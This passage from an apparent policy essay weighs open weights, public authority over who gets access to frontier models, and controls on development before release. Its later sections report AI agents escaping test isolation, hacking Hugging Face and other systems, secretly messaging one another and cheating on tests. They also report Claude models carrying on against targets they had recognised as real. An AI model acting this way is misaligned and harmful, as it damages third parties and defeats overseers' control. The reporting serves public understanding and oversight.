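Having a copy of an open-weight model also gives no right to the next version. Sequoia expects that if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, Western products built on them would keep working but fall behind. That could happen. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), Chinese authorities discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Nine days after that report, President Xi Jinping called for open source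 and sharing, but in the same speech he also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Some observers thought his call for openness settled the question, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

### Single points of failure

If much of an economy relies on a few closed models, a fault in one of them affects everything built on it. The signatories of the July letter warn that closed models can be breached or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and that concentration makes the damage worse. Similarly, computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows and shared the same flaws.

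Dependence also weakens technical control. Engineers may be able to switch off a faulty model, but if hospitals and banks have no substitute, nobody will want to give the order. With several independent models in use, people can stop one and move their work to another.

However, this is an argument for variety, which open weights do not guarantee. Sequoia cites a report that Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69% by February 2026. A hidden flaw in Qwen could therefore appear in thousands of products with different names, and Alibaba could not repair them remotely. Ten competing closed models would be safer in this respect than one dominant open model.

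Spare copies also protect against only some kinds of failure. The argument for them is strong for accidents and outages, where one working copy is enough, as when a second supplier takes over from one that has broken down. It is weak for deliberate attacks. Extra copies make things worse when a single bad one can do the harm, because every additional holder might misuse the model or lose control of it.

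### Competition and concentrated power

A free model that is nearly as good as the best limits what closed developers can charge and what conditions they can impose, because customers can switch to it. Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, told Forlini that he welcomed Chinese models partly for the "price pressure". Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that open models allow more variety in "harnesses", the software that fits a model to a particular task, because anyone can build one for an open model, while a closed provider will build only so many.

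Competition gives the public some control over companies, but it works through customers' choices, so it rewards what buyers notice, such as price and speed. People harmed by a model they never bought cannot respond by switching to a rival, and switching does not help customers avoid a bad practice that the rival has copied.

The Stimson Center and Konwinski are concerned with power more broadly. Both cite Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 in June 2026. When the safeguards flagged suspected distillation, users were switched to a weaker model, at first without being told. AI researchers protested, and within two days Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. Konwinski thinks the deeper fault was that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make". He fears a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do advanced work only if they join one of a few secretive companies or get its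 consent. He argues that safety would suffer, because medicine and aviation became safer when talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes.

The Fable case supports the complaint about who decides, but it also shows that outsiders can sometimes correct a closed developer quickly once they know what it is doing.

Konwinski proposes a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, in which universities and companies would share frontier-scale computing power, state-of-the-art models and staff. It could not match the budgets of the largest companies, but he hopes that scarcity would push its researchers towards ideas that those companies overlook. He does not want unconditional openness, and a commons could exist without anyone publishing the weights of a dangerous model. His argument is therefore a stronger case against control by a few companies than against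 limits on access as such. He co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, which both signed the July letter, so he has a stake in the outcome.

The Stimson Center also argues that guarding access draws money and attention away from repairing vulnerable systems. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency for 2027 while tightening control over models. The proposed cut shows neglect of defence, but it doesn't show that access limits caused that neglect. Project Glasswing, by contrast, combined restricted access with money for defenders. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, as the first model of its kind, but objects to making restriction the long-term plan.

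### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have developed the fullest alternative to access limits. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, treats AI as a powerful but ordinary technology, like electricity or the internet. They reject what they call nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy that they use for any policy limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as a licence to build models or a ban on open weights. They would rather build resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm from any source and recover from it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that limits on the spread of AI become less feasible as more developers reach the frontier, and that they block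 good uses along with bad ones.

They argue first that nonproliferation is hard to enforce. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. A government that wanted to keep such models rare would therefore have to watch more and more people, and criminals would ignore the licensing rules anyway. Even if the policy worked, it would create new dangers, because only researchers at a few companies would have the deep access that safety work needs. A society that relied on it would also be unprepared if someone stole a model's weights or found a much cheaper way to train one. In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan adds that nonproliferation makes such shocks more sudden.

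Resilience includes many measures that hardly anyone in the debate opposes, such as research on risks, early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Narayanan and Kapoor think these would help whatever AI turns out to be. They are more careful about open model releases, which promote competition and defence if AI is a normal technology but could make it harder to control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. For now they recommend pursuing such measures "cautiously" and being ready to change course.

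This admission matters a great deal for technical control. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model highly speculative, partly because they expect a badly behaved system to fail in low-stakes settings long before anyone trusts it with important decisions. Events in July 2026 count against that expectation. OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on internal tests, so they caused harm before anyone had trusted them with anything important. The incident falls far short of a superintelligence escaping human control. It also gives the letter's signatories some support, since the models that did the damage were closed.

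Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. They argue that an intervention is more extraordinary, and needs stronger justification, the more of three features it has. The first is acting on expected harm before there is evidence of actual harm. The second is burdening people who are not responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal misuses. The third is bypassing normal government, for instance through an emergency declaration.

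Some supporters of wide access contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Even so, nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. AI has no such bottleneck, and capable adversaries can catch up within months. These supporters fear that governments would respond by demanding ever more power, first over open weights, then over each new release and perhaps over where researchers may travel. In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

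The three features do not rule out every limit on access. A legislature that passed a licensing law after a serious attack would be using normal procedures and acting on evidence. The objection would still apply in part, because the law would burden companies for other people's crimes and might fail.

Kapoor and Narayanan also accept some early restrictions. They place voluntary pre-release testing low on their scale because it could give defenders time to prepare, and they regard American export controls on chips as a modest measure. They call Project Glasswing important but insufficient, and grant that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. Toner builds a policy around such delays in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She calls the time between when a capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes generally available an "adaptation buffer",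 and wants society to use it to strengthen its defences.

To use that time, Kapoor and Narayanan would extend AI-assisted security testing to the software of schools, hospitals and power grids, and pay experts who report flaws in it. They would counter biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. This requires many agencies and institutions to act together, which they admit the US government does badly. Their strategy could therefore fail if governments neglect the defences, because open models would reach attackers while hospitals are still unprotected.

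Replying to the July letter for Anthropic, Amodei identified the factual disagreement behind much of this debate. He agreed that open weights widen access, increase competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. But he denied that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and thought it "at least as likely" that broad access would help attackers more than defenders. The disagreement is sharpest in biology. Kapoor and Narayanan expect an attacker to need special equipment, controlled materials and practical skill, which gives the authorities several chances to intervene. If Amodei is right that widely available materials could be enough, screening and tracking would catch far fewer attackers, and limits on the model itself would matter much more.

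The letter's argument about defenders is also not enough to justify a general release. Defenders need strong models, but a vetted hospital or security firm can get one without a general release. Open weights would also reach defenders whom no company would think to vet, but they would reach attackers as well.

### Public infrastructure for open models

Most people cannot run an open-weight model themselves, so even those who fully accept the case for open weights have to explain how the wider public would benefit. Tan and colleagues, who support open models, call weights alone "inert" and compare them to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has grown so large that visitors must hire a guide. Someone still has to adapt the model to local needs, build an interface and pay for the chips to run it. Publishing weights therefore widens access mainly for organisations that already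 have money and engineers.

They also doubt that the supply of open models is secure. In January 2026 people were downloading one small Llama model about 6 million times a month, compared with 900,000 for Pythia, from the non-profit group EleutherAI, and 170,000 for a version of OLMo, another non-profit model. Most of the widely used open models thus come from rich companies, which can stop publishing them at any time. Meta has reportedly ended the Llama family and shifted to closed models.

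Their remedy is public AI, in which governments, universities and non-profits would fund and run the computers, data and services that make open models usable, and would answer to the public for them. One early version, the non-profit Public AI Inference Utility, pools donated computing power from several countries to offer free use of models such as Switzerland's Apertus. Another, the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States, lets researchers experiment on the internal workings of open models without owning the hardware. Public hosts could also guarantee auditors access and preserve old versions of models for comparison, which would fix some of the weaknesses of outside testing.

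The results so far are mixed. The non-profit LAION trained image and audio models on public supercomputers, and by January 2026 one of its audio models had 14 million downloads a month. Large language models are more expensive to train. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, has more than 10 million hours of processor time on public supercomputers, yet Tan and colleagues consider its models unremarkable in quality beside Qwen or Kimi. Hedlin thinks the US government would have to commit tens of billions of dollars to get frontier open models from American developers. He wants it to pay only for models that meet set standards of performance and safety, and to see more research into safeguards that users cannot easily remove.

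Critics of public AI expect waste and capture by special interests. In response, Tan and colleagues cite GPS and the physics laboratory CERN. These examples show that public bodies can build advanced technology, but not that they can keep pace with AI companies. Public hosting also lacks some of the appeal of a private copy, because users again depend on an organisation that can watch them or cut them off. Tan and colleagues accept this dependence if the host is accountable to the public, as a library or water utility should be.

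## The case for public authority over who gets access

Some people would restrict access to powerful AI models, and others would publish the weights. Advocates of public authority object to either policy when a company adopts it alone. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* similarly criticises two forecasts of AI's future because in both a few people decide for everyone else. One forecast treats the public as people to protect, and the other treats them as people to mobilise.

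### Why choosing users is a political judgement

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic decided for itself which organisations could use Mythos Preview first. Few people object to helping defenders before attackers, but the aim is hard to apply. The same government may protect hospitals from cyberattacks through one agency and hack journalists' phones through another. A developer that wants to serve only democracies must decide whether an ally whose elections are becoming less free still qualifies, or how to treat a country where two factions claim to be the government. If it helps a small democracy, a powerful autocracy may demand the same treatment.

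A narrower rule, such as access for people who protect critical systems, still requires someone to decide whose systems come first. An American company will probably think first of the systems its American customers use, whereas a Brazilian might think Brazil's own cybersecurity agency has a stronger claim. Even a rule to do no harm requires someone to decide which harms count.

Advocates of public authority argue that any criterion a company uses to choose who gets access to its AI rests on judgements about harm, merit and priority, on which informed people disagree. These judgements affect how well people can protect themselves, including people who have never dealt with the company, did not appoint its managers and cannot remove them. The advocates conclude that a public body should set the criteria, even if the company still applies them.

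On this view, the company lacks legitimacy. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) defines legitimacy as a widespread belief among the people subject to a power that its holders exercise it rightfully. Good results do not guarantee that belief. Social media companies enabled far more people to publish, yet the public came to question why a few firms should control what others could see. Meta responded by setting up an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews content decisions and gives reasons. Abiri thinks such procedures can make a company's decisions less arbitrary but cannot justify its having the power to make them.

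Disclosure alone does not give the public authority over how AI is used. In January 2026 Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" describing how it wants Claude to behave. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, praises its seriousness but objects that publishing a document "does not make its authors accountable to those it governs". Anthropic also said it would not necessarily train models for the US military on the same text. In February the Defense Department demanded the use of Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but had to rely on its contract and its managers' resolve. Abiri credits the company for resisting, but thinks legislatures, treaties and the public should decide whether AI identifies bombing targets.

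### From "political" to "democratic"

The fact that a judgement is political does not mean a democratic body must make it. Newspapers choose which scandals to investigate, and charities choose whom to feed first. Most people accept this because nobody depends on a single newspaper or charity and the law sets limits.

The argument therefore holds only if the choice also has serious consequences for outsiders and they have nowhere else to go. Both conditions were plausibly met in April 2026, when Mythos Preview had few if any equals at finding software flaws. Once several developers offer similar models under different rules, a hospital refused by one can apply to another, and each refusal looks more like an ordinary business decision. The case for public authority is strongest when only one or two companies have a new capability, or when all developers follow the same rule.

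Democratic authority can also work through elected institutions, without a public vote on every applicant. Medicines are regulated this way. Voters elect legislators, who write rules and create agencies to apply them, and courts check the agencies. The Odyssean Institute, a group that promotes citizen deliberation, cites the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who thinks more public participation in AI would use up resources without being the right remedy. He would instead make existing administration more democratic.

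Abiri's definition makes legitimacy depend on what people believe, so a trusted company could have more of it than a distrusted parliament. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) expects that a significant share of Americans would reflexively challenge any values that Congress chose for AI models. Advocates of public authority therefore have a stronger case if they argue that people should be able to correct whoever holds power over them, whether or not they currently trust that person.

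By that standard, government control is not always public control. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, found no published criteria for that choice, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that the government had still not released its framework for reviewing models. Although voters can remove a president and not a chief executive, they cannot judge decisions they never see.

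### Five institutions compared

Five kinds of institution could take over decisions about access. The table shows each in its simplest form, though a real system would probably combine several.

| Institution | Who decides | Who is bound | What a refused user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria in statute | Legislators write the rules, and officials or developers apply them | Every developer under that country's law | Go to court, if the statute gives applicants a right to do so |
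| Independent regulator | Appointed officials, within limits set by law | The developers it regulates | Demand written reasons and appeal to another body |
| Elected oversight | The government decides, and a committee of legislators questions it | The government; developers only indirectly | Complain to a representative |
| Citizens' assembly | Citizens chosen by lot set principles | Nobody, unless a law or contract gives the result force | Ask a later assembly to review the policy |
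| Public ownership | Managers who answer to a public owner | The companies it controls | Complain to the company or put political pressure on its owner |

If a statute sets the rules for access, people can read them before they apply. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, contrasts the EU's AI Act, which gives the EU's AI Office published legal powers to demand documents and evaluate models, with the US executive order of June 2026, which relies on a classified threshold. The EU powers concern the regulator's own access, but legislators could define eligible users just as openly. However, statutes become outdated quickly, and Frazier advises legislators to regulate outcomes rather than technical features such as a model's parameter count.

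A regulator can adapt its rules more easily, so it needs procedures that prevent arbitrary decisions. De Mooy wants each government review of a model to end in one of a few defined outcomes, such as conditional release or a time-limited delay. The government would have to explain its decision in writing, tell the developer how to get a restriction lifted and allow the developer to appeal to another authority. Users need similar rights, since De Mooy expects researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will otherwise never have the standing to negotiate. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) proposes an independently mediated access programme for researchers, which could stop companies from choosing who examines them.

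Elected oversight does little for an individual applicant but can expose a bad policy. De Mooy proposes that officials publish yearly figures on the models they review and report to Congress. If they repeatedly failed to report, the scheme would lapse unless legislators renewed it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) uses three conditions of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: the decision-maker supplies information, an independent forum debates it, and the forum can pass judgement with consequences. Oversight by a committee that can end a scheme could meet all three conditions, while a company that publishes its criteria but hears its own appeals meets only the first.

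In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) proposes that citizens' assemblies decide in advance which values matter and how much risk is acceptable, then judge afterwards whether institutions respected those decisions. Assemblies could also set limits on what officials may do in an emergency. Specialists should still diagnose technical incidents, because this requires speed, expertise and sometimes dangerous information.

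An assembly's decisions have no effect without enforcement, and Frazier proposes to enforce them through government purchasing. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would serve for two years and select three constitutions for AI models. Developers could ignore all three, but the government would not buy their models if they did. The council would decide how models behave rather than who uses them, but a government could attach access criteria to its contracts in the same way.

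Senator Bernie Sanders favours public ownership. His bill of June 2026 would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and put the proceeds in a fund under an independent commission (Cappelletti, 2026, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI*). Sanders estimates the fund at nearly $7 trillion. *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Sanders he supported public shareholding but not a 50% stake.

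The annual payments and public spending in Sanders' plan would spread AI's profits more than control over it. A fund that voted half the shares could probably change a company's access policy, but it would also gain when the company sold more. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would have an incentive never to let the companies fail. Because of these incentives, a user who was refused access would still need an independent body to hear the complaint. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) goes further and would treat models and the computing power for training them as a commons, a resource that its users govern together. But it warns that shared public computing also needs principles for allocating it, so common ownership alone would not settle who gets access.

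### The ladder from consultation to shared authority

A "say" for citizens can mean anything from a survey to a veto. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, arranged forms of participation on a ladder. On the lower rungs the authorities inform or consult people, and on the upper ones they share power or hand it over. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, define six levels for AI, using rules on persuasion by AI systems as their example. For rules on who may use a restricted model, the levels would work like this:

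- **Level 0:** The company writes the rules alone.
- **Level 1:** The company consults citizens when it likes, on questions it has chosen, and interprets their advice as it sees fit.
- **Level 2:** Citizens write complete rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them under a procedure fixed in advance.
- **Level 3:** The citizens' rules bind the company, provided they are feasible.
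- **Level 4:** A binding process starts automatically, for instance whenever the company builds a model with a certain level of hacking ability.
- **Level 5:** Democratic institutions also decide when and how such processes take place, and check one another.

A company can be at different levels for different decisions, and it can agree to be bound for a limited time, such as two years.

Most existing exercises are near the bottom of the scale. Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's 2023 consultation on Claude's principles at roughly Level 1. OpenAI funded ten teams that year to test democratic methods, but the Odyssean Institute points out that their work was purely advisory. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that most research on participation in AI also stops at informing or consulting people.

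Elmqvist and colleagues doubt that communities can realistically take part in training the largest models, which can cost more than a billion dollars, and concentrate on systems that people build on top of them. Cost is less of an obstacle to sharing decisions about access, because citizens don't need a data centre to decide whether hospitals should get access before banks.

A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a binding process can lock a company into a bad decision if the participants are unrepresentative, poorly informed or open to manipulation. The company must also be able to bind itself legally or technically, and the public must know about the process and accept it.

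Access to an AI system does not by itself give people more say in decisions about it. Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, a thesis about AI in city government, counts access to a useful system among "privilege rights", and the authority to change a system, restrict it or withdraw permission for it among "power rights". Every organisation in Project Glasswing received a privilege, but that privilege did not give any of them power over the criteria for admitting others.

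### Secrecy, speed, expertise and majorities

Officials may object that published thresholds would show rivals what the government fears and help developers stay just below them. De Mooy replies that US export rules have for decades listed the encryption key lengths and computer speeds that bring a product under control, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Hacking ability is harder to express as a number than key length, and De Mooy accepts that a measure such as training compute can serve only as a first screen. But the criteria for deciding which users get access need much less secrecy. Anthropic already publishes the requirements for its cybersecurity tiers, and a regulator could publish its own.

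Public procedures may also be too slow. RUSI concedes that standards bodies move more slowly than governments responding to a security threat, and suggests agreeing on minimum disclosure rules and published criteria before formal standards. De Mooy would set a maximum period for reviewing a model, after which the developer could release it unless the government invoked a specific legal power. This protects developers from endless delay, but if the regulator is short of staff, the public bears the risk. A capability that is rare when members of Frazier's council take office may be common before their two-year terms end, so general principles would last longer than lists of models or approved users.

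Frazier would address council members' lack of expertise by giving them three months of training and having them choose among finished constitutions instead of drafting their own. Members would need less technical knowledge, but whoever prepared the training and the constitutions would gain influence over the result.

The hardest of these objections is that a majority may exclude a minority. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, explain that polls identify what most people prefer and can miss a danger that only a small group faces. Voting systems that give more weight to strong preferences do not restrain a majority that strongly opposes equal treatment. Discussion can also fail, because the people most affected may be absent or the organiser may keep awkward questions off the agenda. An assembly might put clinics for undocumented migrants last in line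 for access to a model.

Cohen and Suzor propose letting people challenge decisions as well as take part in them. Affected groups need independent information, the means to organise, and a separation of powers so that nobody judges complaints against their own decisions. An assembly therefore works better alongside a court or regulator that can overrule an unfair result.

### A hypothetical hospital in Kenya

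A hypothetical public hospital in Nairobi keeps its patient records in software from a small local firm. The hospital asks an American AI developer for access to a restricted model that can find flaws in the code. The developer refuses because it has never heard of the firm and cannot tell whether the hospital's network is secure.

If a US statute set the criteria, the hospital could at least find out whether it qualified for access. A law that gave priority to American infrastructure would openly exclude it, while a law that covered any hospital with adequate security would give it a claim to access. The hospital's ability to enforce that claim in an American court would depend on how Congress had written the law.

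A regulator might help the hospital more. If the regulator cited the insecure network in its written reasons, the hospital could repair it and appeal. The regulator could also order a compromise like Claude Security, so that the hospital received a list of flaws without operating the model itself. But a regulator that had to put American security first might still refuse.

A Kenyan hospital applying for access has no representative in Congress, so congressional oversight would help it only if Kenya's government raised the matter or an American committee noticed that officials were turning away foreign hospitals. A citizens' assembly would not judge the application itself, but it might already have decided whether protecting patients matters equally everywhere or Americans come first. Without any Kenyan members, it seems more likely to have put Americans first. If the American public owned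 half of the developer, the hospital could be a customer but would not be an owner.

Kenyan institutions could hear the hospital's complaint, but they could not easily compel a company on another continent to serve it.

### The claims of people outside the developer's country

According to RUSI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Fried explains in *Who Governs the Machine?*, a Hudson Institute report, that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The shutdown lasted nineteen days. An official French advisory council called it the arrival of the "kill switch" that people had warned about.

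RUSI calls this trend securitisation, which means treating an issue as a threat so urgent that a small group may decide it outside ordinary politics. It accepts that frontier models raise real security problems but wants shared, published rules for who gets what kind of access. The rules would follow established practice in computer security, such as giving people only the access they need and for a limited time. They would also strengthen companies' bargaining position, because each company now negotiates with Washington on its own, and one that the government has just labelled a security risk can hardly refuse a "voluntary" request.

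Fried focuses more on the contest between governments and companies. The US government treats frontier models as strategic assets under its authority, the companies want to keep their discretion, and Europe is trying to regulate while depending less on both. Fried expects that access may become "a geopolitical privilege rather than a commercial service". Fried also sets out the Pentagon's side of its dispute with Anthropic more fully than Abiri does. The Pentagon's argument is that deciding what counts as a weapon is a legal and political matter, and that a supplier that can cut off service during a war has leverage over elected leaders. This supports the view that companies should not decide alone, but accepting the argument would transfer the decision to a national government rather than to everyone the decision affects.

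This is a serious problem for anyone who defends public authority on democratic grounds. If Anthropic lacks standing because the people it affects cannot remove its managers, then Congress lacks standing over Kenyans, who cannot remove its members. A 2023 essay in Fortune called for a global, democratic approach to governing AI. Tech Policy Press reported in 2025 that campaigners had launched a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly in New York, but noted that most experiments with citizen deliberation on AI lack a strategy for dealing with powerful states. Unless those states agreed to be bound, a global assembly would stay at Level 1.

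Fair procedures are easier to extend across borders than votes. Foreign inventors can apply for American patents and appeal against a refusal, although they have no say in American patent law. A regulator could likewise give foreign hospitals the right to apply for access, receive reasons for a decision and appeal against it. Other people would still make the rules, but officials would find the hospitals harder to ignore.

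Countries that get neither a vote nor a fair hearing can look for models elsewhere. RUSI expects restrictions on American models to push more governments towards open weights and national projects. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and British defence and engineering companies have announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model.

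## The case for controlling development before release

Laws and company policies about who may use a model apply to people outside the company that built it. Some researchers, campaigners and AI executives think these rules come too late. They want to regulate training and internal deployment, which is a developer's own use of a model it has not released.

### Why internal use matters

Developers sometimes run an unreleased model with fewer safeguards than customers will get. They have good reason to, since a test of the worst a model can do would reveal little if filters blocked the answers. But this means a very capable model can be running with little protection inside the developer's own organization, the one place access limits don't cover.

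Developers also use their models to build the next ones. Willison noted in August 2026 that Anthropic was producing 80% of its code with its own tool, Claude Code, and that OpenAI had used its model Sol to cut the cost of serving its models by 20%. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when AI systems help create better AI systems, which then help create still better ones. This process doesn't depend on release, because a company that kept its best model from every customer could still use it to train a stronger one.

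Controlling development before release matters because safety work takes time. According to *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next stage's systems won't be disastrous. AI systems can do much of the safety research, but they need time for it too. Limiting public access doesn't provide that time if development continues at full speed.

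### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, and OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around the isolation, entered Hugging Face's systems, ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. They also broke into an application on another cloud platform, Modal, and gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's customers lost no data.

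OpenAI never meant to release what it calls Internal Model 1, the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Nobody had told the agents to carry out the attack. They were looking for answers to test problems, most of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, but their efforts did not improve their test scores. Earlier training had rewarded similar kinds of cheating. Agents that should have worked separately found a way to leave one another messages and began to divide up the work. One agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to the goal of solving the task.

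The attack was larger than people first thought. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI could have switched the agents off at any time, but for weeks it didn't know that it needed to. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July, security staff dealt with an outage that the agents had caused, but the leaders of that response didn't realise that the agents were communicating, and testing resumed. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover the intrusion, three days after Hugging Face had announced it.

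OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It quarantined the weights of Internal Model 1, delayed some training of its frontier models and tightened its monitoring. It also accepted that it might have to slow the growth of its models' abilities so that safeguards could keep up.

### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. In six of them, Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest case was in April. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, they were connected to the internet.

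Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In all four of its runs, the model eventually identified the target as real in its reasoning, but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model then entered more of that company's systems. The third model, a research prototype that Anthropic does not plan to release, broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had noticed nothing. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of unauthorised access, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

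Anthropic regards the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because it had misinformed the models about their surroundings. It also says that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the models' actions. This means that its customers were using better-guarded models than its testers were. In September Anthropic put two newer models through a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case. Both took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at "concerning rates". They took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result may be weak evidence of how they would treat real targets.

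Only some of the incidents support slowing development. Correct network settings and clearer instructions might have prevented Anthropic's first three incidents. The OpenAI case is more worrying, because the agents found new ways out after the company had closed some of the old ones, and stronger models will presumably be better at this.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time". But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist.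 The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

The signatories did not call for an immediate slowdown, which helped the statement attract people who disagree about much else. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thinks the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while another OpenAI signatory opposes stopping. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

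Mowshowitz cites an early count, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn, in which about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed the statement. The statement is therefore good evidence that many senior people in the industry are worried, but not that most employees are.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, thought the statement was too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately. He also doubts that security measures could contain AI systems that were rapidly improving themselves.

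### Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026) went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, but he changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what misaligned agents could do together. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a forecast, and the attack on Hugging Face did little economic harm.

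Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they could check its training and safety practices as well as its finished models. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to this step immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

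Amodei stressed that companies could keep training models while pacing development. They would take the time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger and would give the public more time to deliberate.

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, set "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and govern the pace of frontier development. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He added, in passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws, and that complying with the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes.

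The plan would also suit Anthropic commercially. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and an agreement among today's leading companies could help them stay ahead. Outside evaluators could partly address this concern by checking whether the companies were using the time for safety.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

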